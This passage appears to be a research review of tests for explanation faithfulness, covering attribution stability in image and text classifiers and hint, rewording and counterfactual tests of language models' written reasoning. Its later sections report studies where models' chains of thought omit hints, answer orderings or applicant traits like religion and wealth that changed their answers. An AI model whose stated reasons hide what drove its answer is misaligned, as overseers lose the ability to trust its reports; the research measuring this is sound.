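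The largest change in any label's probability was 0.004. That is weak evidence that the prediction was stable, because when Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary attacks for comparison, changes of 0.001 to 0.006 accompanied a different predicted label. X-Shift did keep the label in both examples used for that comparison. It is also unclear how well the search controls the map. In a test of its components, overlap was 0.79 for the full attack and 0.72 without the main term for moving the map, so the map moved more without that term.

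### Explanations under ordinary changes

In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods* (2023), Tětková and Hansen tested whether explanations also change under image edits that were not chosen to change them. They took 391 ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, changed the brightness, hue and saturation of each, and rotated, scaled and shifted it. After a rotation, they compared the new explanation map with a rotated copy of the old one, since a good map should turn with the picture.

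As each change grew stronger, they tracked the correlation between the new and old maps and the probability of the right class. They then divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. A ratio below 1 means that the explanation changed more than the prediction.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
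| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the class score backward through the network, layer by layer. The table shows its most stable version. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals on the way back. Training the network on altered photographs barely changed these results.

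Most explanations moved more than the predictions did, and some moved far more. The exact ratios mean less, because a correlation of 0.5 isn't the same amount of change as a halved probability. The low correlations for shifts may also partly reflect real changes inside the network. ResNet-50 subsamples, so it keeps different detector responses after a small shift, and a faithful pixel-by-pixel map should show that.

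Vascotto and colleagues studied eight public tabular datasets. They made at least 100 variants of each record by moving its numbers partway toward those of a typical record nearby, to keep the variants realistic. They averaged the rank correlation between the record's explanation and those of its variants, and suggested 0.80 as the default threshold for calling an explanation robust. They also flagged any record whose neighbors had unstable explanations, even if its own looked stable.

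Their design can't show whether explanations changed more than predictions did, because they discarded every variant that changed the predicted class. Vascotto and colleagues assume that unstable explanations cluster in areas where equally accurate networks disagree about the answer, and they propose checking this with three networks. If the assumption holds, an unstable explanation is a reason to double-check the prediction, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

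*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is much harder to interpret. The researchers computed SHAP scores for film reviews and measured how similar the scores were between different reviews with the same label. For BERT, the average similarity was 0.110 on the original reviews and 0.095 after they replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms.

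This doesn't compare a review with its own paraphrase. "The film was dull" and "I left after ten minutes" are both negative, but a faithful explanation should point to different words in each, so low similarity between the two explanations isn't a fault. Sakib and colleagues also don't report how often the synonyms changed predictions, so their results don't show whether the explanations or the predictions changed more.

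### The argument from stability

The case for treating an unstable explanation as unfaithful goes like this:

1. Two inputs are similar, and the model gives the same output for both.
2. When that happens, the model has the same reasons both times.
3. A faithful explanation reports the model's reasons.
4. The explanation changed.
5. Therefore, at least one of the two explanations is unfaithful.

The second premise is the extra assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg stated in 2020. Ivankay and colleagues rely on it when they count fragile attributions as unfaithful. Ju and colleagues objected in 2021 that the model's reasoning may have changed, in which case the explanation should change too. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, give this objection as one reason many researchers hesitate to use stability to measure faithfulness.

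A simple model shows that the objection is right. Let f(a, b) be the larger of a and b. The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) both give an output of 1.00, and each number changes by only 0.01 from one input to the other.

| Explanation | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) | 1.00, 0 | 0, 1.00 |
| SHAP, with zero for a missing number | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |
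| Always mark the first number | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

The gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and it is correct at both inputs. At (1.00, 0.99), slightly raising the first number raises the output by the same amount, and slightly raising the second has no effect. At (0.99, 1.00), these effects are swapped. The inputs are similar and the outputs are identical, but the output comes from the first number at one input and from the second at the other.

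SHAP hardly changes, and it is also correct. It measures how the output would change if a number were missing, and either number alone is enough to produce nearly the same output. The function is the same in both rows, so the difference in stability comes from what each method measures.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If we move the baseline for integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), the attributions at (1.00, 0.99) change from 1.00 and 0 to about 0.02 and 0.48, even though the input and the model stay the same. The second number is larger than the first along 98% of the new path, so it gets nearly all the attribution.

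Real networks switch in the same way. A ReLU network's gradient changes when the input crosses from one linear region into another, and Sotoudeh and Thakur found many such crossings between an image and its attacked version. The unstable gradient is accurate because the network's slope really does change. But it may still be a poor guide to what the model generally relies on. If an attribution changes when "film" becomes "movie", it doesn't support a claim about film reviews in general, even if it is right about that one review.

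The last row of the table shows that a stable explanation can be unfaithful. A method that always marks the first word of a review would score perfectly on every stability test, but it would highlight "The" in "The film was dull" whatever the model did.

Guided backpropagation comes close to this. It was among the most stable methods that Tětková and Hansen tested, but it did poorly when they blacked out the pixels it ranked highest and measured how much the network's confidence fell. They cite Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation depends little on the model and partly reconstructs the picture. A small change to the picture would change such a reconstruction only slightly, which would explain the method's stability.

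The stability argument does work when we have separate grounds for thinking the model's reasons stayed the same. If two runs of LIME on the same sentence give the word "dull" a weight of 0.6 and then −0.1, the weights can't both be accurate, because the model and the input didn't change.

CLIP's patch map has a different weakness, which exists whether or not anyone attacks the image. CLIP chooses a label using a single summary of the whole image, while the map uses separate outputs for the patches. Those final patch outputs can change without affecting the summary, so they don't determine the label.

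### What a search adds

A search for unstable explanations tends to find the inputs where the second premise is false. Suppose we pick the two inputs to the larger-of-two function at random between 0 and 1, and may change each by up to 0.01. A random change reverses the gradient for about 0.7% of pairs. A search can reverse it for about 4%, because it succeeds whenever the two numbers are within 0.02 of each other. After each of these reversals, the new gradient is a correct explanation, because the model has switched from one number to the other.

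Searching also exaggerates the effect of random noise in the explanation method. Suppose repeated LIME runs on the same sentence have an average correlation of 0.80 with a reference run, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If a search tries 50 synonyms that make no difference and keeps the lowest correlation, it will report about 0.69. A fair control would be to run LIME 50 times on the unchanged sentence and keep the lowest correlation.

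How much a search adds depends heavily on the method. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, compares attacks with ordinary changes to pictures of skin lesions. They blurred the maps slightly, so that neighboring pixels counted as similar, and scored the agreement between the maps before and after each change from 0 to 1. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255 and had to preserve the label.

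| Method and network | Attack | Lower contrast | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, ResNet-50 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| AttnLRP, vision transformer | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Grad-CAM++ uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions, and its maps were far more stable under ordinary changes than under attack. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, and the attack disturbed its maps no more than lower contrast did. The attack disturbed the maps from AttnLRP, a form of relevance propagation for transformers, less than either ordinary change did. This can happen because compression can alter pixels by much more than 2/255, and because a gradient search can fail to find the worst change.

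The comparison is rough because Repetto and colleagues attacked only 100 images but applied the ordinary changes to the whole test set. Lower contrast reduced ResNet-50's accuracy only from 91% to 90%. Compression reduced it to 77%, which means that many of those maps changed along with the prediction.

Changes found by search matter most when someone might want to mislead the person reading the explanation. Babadi and Karimipour give the example of a chest X-ray that a system correctly labels as pneumonia while its map highlights an irrelevant area. A doctor might reject the right diagnosis because of the map. It makes little difference to the doctor whether the map is wrong or the attacker has made the model use the irrelevant area.

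### Planting the right answer

The surest way to test an explanation is to build a model whose answers have a known cause. For example, researchers could add the made-up word "zorp" to half of the reviews in a training set and label all of those negative, whatever else they contain. They would then check that adding "zorp" to a new positive review makes the trained model call it negative, and that removing it restores the original label. A faithful attribution for these answers must rank "zorp" at or near the top, and should keep it there when "film" is replaced with "movie". In this setting, an unstable explanation is evidence of unfaithfulness.

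Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier allows a similar check for images. It ignored the noisy left half of each picture, so a faithful map of its gradient must be nearly blank on that side.

Planted answers are a limited test because one strong cue is much easier to identify than the many faint patterns an ordinary network combines. A method that fails to find "zorp" is clearly unreliable, but finding it doesn't rule out failure on ordinary reviews.

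### Should the explanation change when the answer does?

Manna and Sett propose the converse of a stability test, which they call adversarial sensitivity. They search for small edits that change the model's answer and check that the explanation changes too, on the grounds that a different answer must have different reasons. Their edits include synonyms, typos, and new names and numbers. They measure the change as

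d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

where τ is a rank correlation. Identical rankings give 0, exactly reversed rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.5 on average. These are their results for BERT on film reviews, with synonym edits:

| Method | Confidence lost when its top words are deleted | Change in explanation when the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.71 |
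| Integrated gradients × input | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients, without multiplying by the input | 0.19 | 0.53 |

A method that always marks the first word would fail the test, because its ranking would never change. But a method that ranked words at random would score about 0.5 and easily beat the gradient. Manna and Sett say that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so they use it only to reject methods.

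Even calling the test necessary is too strong. An attack can reverse a linear model's answer without changing its weights. The gradient of the class score is the list of weights, so it correctly stays the same, yet it would fail the test.

High scores can also arise simply because the model's chosen label changes. If "dull" counts for the negative label, it counts against the positive one. An explanation of whichever label the model chose may therefore reverse its signs when the label changes, even if the model treats each word as before. This effect should be strongest when there are only two labels. On a news dataset with four labels, Manna and Sett found lower scores for every method except the gradient, which is consistent with this effect but doesn't prove it.

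### Allowing for changes in the model

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that most stability tests count the model's own fragility as a fault in the explanation. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel value made a network misclassify about half the copies of an image, although the copies looked similar to the original. They therefore count two images as similar only if both their pixels and the network's scores for the predicted class are close. They train a small image generator for each picture to produce such images, then average the distance between the original's attributions and those of the generated copies.

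They tested this on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained network for each. Their new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks, while an older stability measure often didn't. This is good evidence that the new measure depends less on how well the network was trained.

It doesn't solve the main problem, though. The pair (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) would pass their similarity test with identical outputs, and the gradient would still look unstable, because matching outputs don't guarantee that the model reached them in the same way. The outputs also don't have to match closely. In their examples, the class score could differ by up to 5, enough to lower a probability from 99.9% to about 87% if the other scores stay the same. Since the measure is a plain distance, dividing all of a method's attributions by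 ten would also make the method look ten times as robust.

Kiourti and colleagues also found that SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, their measure of whether the attributions predict the effect of removing pixels. Integrated gradients had low robustness but higher fidelity. Someone who chose SmoothGrad for its stability, based on Repetto and colleagues' results, might therefore get a less faithful explanation.

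### The trouble with deleting the evidence

Fidelity scores also have a problem, because deleting words or pixels can make an input unnatural. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) hid words one at a time, starting with those that integrated gradients ranked highest, until the model's answer changed. In a review that praised "beautiful images and solemn words", hiding the three top-ranked words lowered confidence in the positive label from 99.1% to 71.7%. Hiding two more raised it to 94.8%, although almost nothing positive remained in the text.

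The results also depended greatly on the model. BERT and RoBERTa were almost equally good at spotting toxic comments, with macro F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But RoBERTa's answer never changed on 86% of the comments, however many words the researchers hid, compared with 9% for BERT. About nine in ten comments in that dataset were harmless, and hiding words in a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa may therefore have been right to keep the same answer, but the explanations received a low score because it did.

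Crothers and colleagues conclude that deletion tests can compare explanations of a single model but shouldn't be used to decide which of two models is easier to explain. Tětková and Hansen's test of guided backpropagation compared explanations within one network, and Nie and colleagues give a separate reason to doubt the method. The finding that SmoothGrad has low fidelity also comes from comparisons within each network, but the evidence is weaker because it comes only from replacing pixels.

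## Can input changes test the reasons a language model writes down?

Rewording a question can show that a language model's written explanation leaves something out. If the model gives different answers to two questions that mean the same thing, the wording helped cause each answer, and an explanation that cites only the content is incomplete. If the answers match, the test doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful.

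The test applies to both kinds of written explanation that Sun distinguishes. Natural language explanations justify an answer in ordinary sentences, while chain-of-thought reasoning is the series of steps a model writes before it answers.

### Finding a missing cause

Suppose someone asks a model about an apartment, then asks again in slightly different words:

| Wording | Answer | Reason given |
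|---|---|---|
| "An apartment would cost 35% of my take-home pay. Can I afford it?" | No | 35% is above the usual guideline of 30%. |
| "Can I afford an apartment that would cost 35% of my take-home pay?" | Yes | 35% leaves nearly two-thirds of your pay for everything else. |

The argument that these explanations are incomplete goes like this:

1. The two questions mean the same thing, and nothing else differed between the two runs.
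2. The model answered no to one and yes to the other.
3. So the wording was one of the causes of each answer, because the other wording would have produced the other answer.
4. Neither explanation mentions the wording.
5. Therefore, each explanation leaves out a cause.

Both reasons may still have affected the answers. But the 35% figure was the same each time, so it can't explain why the model answered no instead of yes. Someone who read only one of the explanations would think the figure had determined the answer.

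Now suppose the model had answered no both times and cited the 30% guideline. It might have applied the guideline, or it might answer no to every question about affording things and then add a suitable reason. The rewording test would give the same result either way.

### Noise, near ties and endless causes

A changed answer may be due to chance, so the control is again to run each wording many times. If the model answers "no" in 45 of 50 runs with one wording and 15 of 50 with the other, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

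The model may also have been so close to a tie that almost any change to the input would have switched its answer. The wording is then still a cause, but a minor one, and leaving it out of the explanation is less serious than leaving out how uncertain the answer was. Measuring how far the answer's probability moved controls for this.

When testers apply the same kind of change to many questions, they can account for both noise and near ties with McNemar's test, which compares how many answers flipped in each direction. If the change has no consistent effect, about as many answers should flip from no to yes as from yes to no. With 100 flips, a split at least as uneven as 65 to 35 would then happen only about 0.3% of the time. The test can miss a change that pushes some answers toward yes and others toward no, as rewording often does, so testers still need to run individual questions repeatedly.

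A third objection is that no useful explanation lists every cause, since a complete list would include the model's training data. The control is to measure the effects of the factors the explanation does mention. Leaving out the wording is harmless if it has little effect compared with the 35% figure, but misleading if it changes the answer more than a large change in the rent would.

### Inserted words and planted hints

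In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested chain-of-thought reasoning by reordering the options in example questions so that the right answer was always (A), or by adding a suggestion that a certain answer was right. Models then chose (A) or the suggested answer more often, but the reasoning they wrote gave other grounds for the choice.

Reordering a question's options doesn't change its meaning, so an explanation that doesn't mention the order has an omission of the kind described above. A suggestion adds information, and a model may reasonably rely on one from an expert, but people reading its reasoning need to know that it did.

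Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the new explanations mentioned them. In one case, a small model compared "A tall person in a suit" with a description of a man in a black suit playing in a symphony. It answered that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", the model reasonably answered that the two contradicted each other, but its explanation, that a man is not a tall person, did not mention "blue".

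For each item, they tried up to 16 insertions from a trained editing model and 16 random adjectives or adverbs. For 31% to 59% of items, depending on the dataset and model, they found at least one insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the model's written reasons. Because they made so many attempts per item, these figures measure how easily a tester can find an omission, not how often one inserted word causes one.

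Atanasova and colleagues acknowledged that an inserted word might change a model's answer by shifting its attention to another part of the text, without the word itself being the reason for the new answer. A model could also pass the test by copying the whole question into every explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) raises the broader concern that such tests may measure only whether a model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other, not whether the explanations describe what happened inside the model.

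In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models acknowledged the hints that changed their answers 69.7% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. It also depended on the hint:

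| Hint | Changed answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For the table, one language model was the judge. A second method, which combined keyword matching with three other models, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found, and attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a looser standard for acknowledgment.

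Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some switches to the hinted answer may have happened by chance. This matters most for the sixth kind of change, which moved the wrong answer to position (A) without adding any text. It is the only one of the six that preserves meaning, and it produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3%. Chance could account for many of these, and Young left them out of the comparison between hints. The study's evidence about meaning-preserving changes is therefore weak, although its evidence about hints is good.

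The results also depend on whether testers read the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint changed the answer of an open-weight reasoning model. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. Someone who read only the final answers would find no acknowledgment of the hint in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about one in eight for someone who read the reasoning.

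### Mentioning a cue and deciding to use it

A chain of thought can mention a hint without revealing that the model relied on it. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked whether the reasoning included a decision to tailor the answer. The study gave 15 open-weight models, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, cues about the user's views along with questions like how to vote on resettling refugees.

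Some cues stated the user's preference directly, and others were raw emails or browsing histories that implied it. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. All 15 models less often reported a decision to tailor their answers when the cue only implied the preference, and also when the cue came from a tool. The gap in reporting rates between user messages and tool outputs ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

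The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates. Each question came with cues for two opposite views, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would still match half of them. Across the conditions, the models' answers matched the cue 43% to 58% of the time. Gema and colleagues reduced the number of coincidental matches by excluding cases where the model had already taken a firm position without a cue. But some of the remaining matches may be coincidences, and a model that didn't tailor its answer to the cue has no tailoring to report.

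### Changing one fact at a time

Tests that change the content of a question support different conclusions from those that change only its form:

| Edit | What it tests | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question or reorder its options | Whether the explanation leaves out a cause unrelated to the content | The answer changes, and the explanation cites only content |
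| Change a fact the explanation doesn't mention | Whether the explanation leaves out a relevant fact | The answer changes |
| Change a fact the explanation cites | Whether the cited fact mattered | The answer stays the same although nothing else supports it |

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, combine tests of facts that a model's explanation mentions and facts it leaves out into one score. In the opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with different strengths. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age and personal traits but never gender.

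The full method has five steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, genders and traits.
2. It rewrites the question to remove or replace one concept, and keeps everything else the same.
3. The tested model answers the original and each edited question 50 times.
4. The causal effect of a concept is the difference between the answers before and after the edit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

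   Σ P′(y)·ln(P′(y)/P(y))

   where P(y) is the share of answer y before the edit and P′(y) its share afterward. If several edits change the same concept, their divergences are averaged.
5. The effect that the explanations imply is the share of them that present the concept as a reason for the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation, across concepts, between this share and the causal effect.

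For the nursing example, the effect of gender is 0.70·ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30·ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42, and the effect implied by the explanations is zero. Running each question 50 times reduces sampling noise, and the size of the effect distinguishes a near tie from a large shift. Comparing concepts also answers the objection that explanations can't list everything, because a model can leave out minor causes and still score well if it mentions the important ones.

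GPT-4o's answers to another question show how a low score comes about. The question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| The task each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% |

The correlation between these two columns is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34, because their statistical model also uses results from other questions, which makes scores based on only three concepts less erratic.

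GPT-4o almost always answered that it couldn't tell, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the question. When Matton and colleagues removed the details about the men's wealth, the question was just as ambiguous, but the model often picked the man who had asked for help. They suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judging people by social group. Declining to answer was sensible, but the explanations left out the influence of the men's wealth.

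Across 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On 30 medical exam questions, they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so these results don't show that GPT-3.5, the older model, gave more faithful explanations. The individual cases are more informative. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

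### Small effects across thousands of decisions

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for features that affect a model's decisions but are missing from its written reasons. They had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. Another language model proposed features that might matter, then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature. The researchers reported a feature if changing it flipped decisions significantly more often in one direction than the other (McNemar's test) and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.

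The unmentioned effects were mostly between 2 and 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minority applicants. In the result closest to a pure change of wording, Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.4 percentage points more often when applications had a formal tone.

In the main example, adding a sentence about an applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. In its written reasoning, Claude treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one case and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

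The reported effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 pairs flipped, about 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Most of the flips could be due to noise or near ties, so a single pair can't show that religion caused that decision. This also makes the 12.4% figure harder to interpret, because there is no reason for Claude to cite religion when a decision flipped by chance. If all the citations came from the 90 or so extra flips in one direction, Claude would have cited religion in nearly half of those. There is strong evidence that religion affected some decisions, but it is less certain how often the model hid this.

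Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method by giving Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favor certain applicants. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. When they told the model to state its bias openly, the method correctly reported no hidden bias in any of the 40 cases.

### When is an incomplete explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In their experiments, three small models failed to mention at least 80% of the hints that changed their answers. But in many settings, replacing the written reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that had failed the hint test, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

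They also used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Even when the written reasoning didn't mention a hint, part of the hint's effect passed through it. For example, a professor's suggestion might lead a model to write mainly arguments for that option, and those arguments might then produce the answer. The reasoning would be a cause of the answer, but a reader wouldn't know why it was one-sided.

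Zaman and Srivastava's third piece of evidence is weaker. They sampled many explanations for each question and found that, about 90% of the time, at least one of 16 explanations from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor's hint. But a 13% chance of mentioning it in each explanation would be enough to produce a rate of 89%. The result shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user who reads only one explanation would still usually not see it mentioned. For two less obvious kinds of hints, taking more samples made little difference.

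Tests of inputs and outputs also can't show which internal steps are missing from the written reasoning. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small models for features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it reasoned first. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing random ones. Some of the important features corresponded to ideas that never appeared in the written reasoning.

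### Different reasons for the same answer

A model may give the same answer to two wordings but different reasons. Suppose it refuses a loan both times, once because the applicant's income is low and once because of a past default. Either fact might be enough for a refusal, in which case both explanations cite a real reason. Or the model might refuse because of something else and add whichever reason comes to hand. Changing one fact at a time can't distinguish these possibilities:

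| Income | Past default | Decision if either fact is enough | Decision if something else is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Low | No | Refuse | Refuse |
| High | No | Approve | Refuse |

The tester has to change both facts together. If the model still refuses, both explanations left out something that was enough for a refusal. Each cited fact might also have been enough, so the tester should put each one into an otherwise excellent application and see whether the model refuses it.

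Atanasova and colleagues tested sufficiency in a similar way by building new inputs from the reasons in an explanation. One model generated the explanation that people who are talking aren't necessarily having a chat. But when the researchers gave it the sentences "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it classified the second as following from the first. On a common-sense task, 23% to 40% of explanations failed this kind of test.

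In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026) test models' explanations of pictures while allowing that a model may have several reasons, each sufficient for its answer. If a model recognizes a car by its headlights, tires and windshield, it should still recognize the car after an image editor removes the headlights, but its new explanation shouldn't cite them. In one of their examples, a model said it recognized a racket by its strings, and it gave the same answer and reason after the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface.

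Across 300 picture questions, six models gave both an acceptable answer and an acceptable explanation in only 44% to 60% of tests. Ding and colleagues chose questions sensitive to these picture edits, so the failure rate on ordinary pictures may be lower. They treat a failure as evidence of unfaithfulness, though it can also mean that the model misread the edited picture. A pass shows only that these edits revealed no inconsistency.

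Before attributing a change in reasons to the rewording, a tester should ask the original question several times. If the reasons vary as much without rewording, the model is probably choosing among them at random. Different reasons are more suspicious when they can't both be true of the model, such as when income is decisive in one explanation and irrelevant to the same application in another.

Similar reasons don't prove faithfulness either. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the chains of thought a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. They were 96% as similar to each other as chains of thought that led to the same answer, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change significantly. Similarity measures can miss a small but decisive difference, because two texts may discuss the same facts but give more weight to different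 ones.

A better test is whether the reasons predict what the model will do next. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the idea that someone who reads a model's reasoning should be able to predict its answer to a related question. *Position* (2026) proposes changing the factors that were decisive according to the reasoning and checking whether the model behaves as the reasoning implies. One explanation of the refused loan might be that the low income was decisive, which implies that the model will approve the loan at a higher income. The other might be that the default was enough for a refusal, which implies that the model will still refuse. Rerunning the application with only the income changed would show which prediction is wrong.
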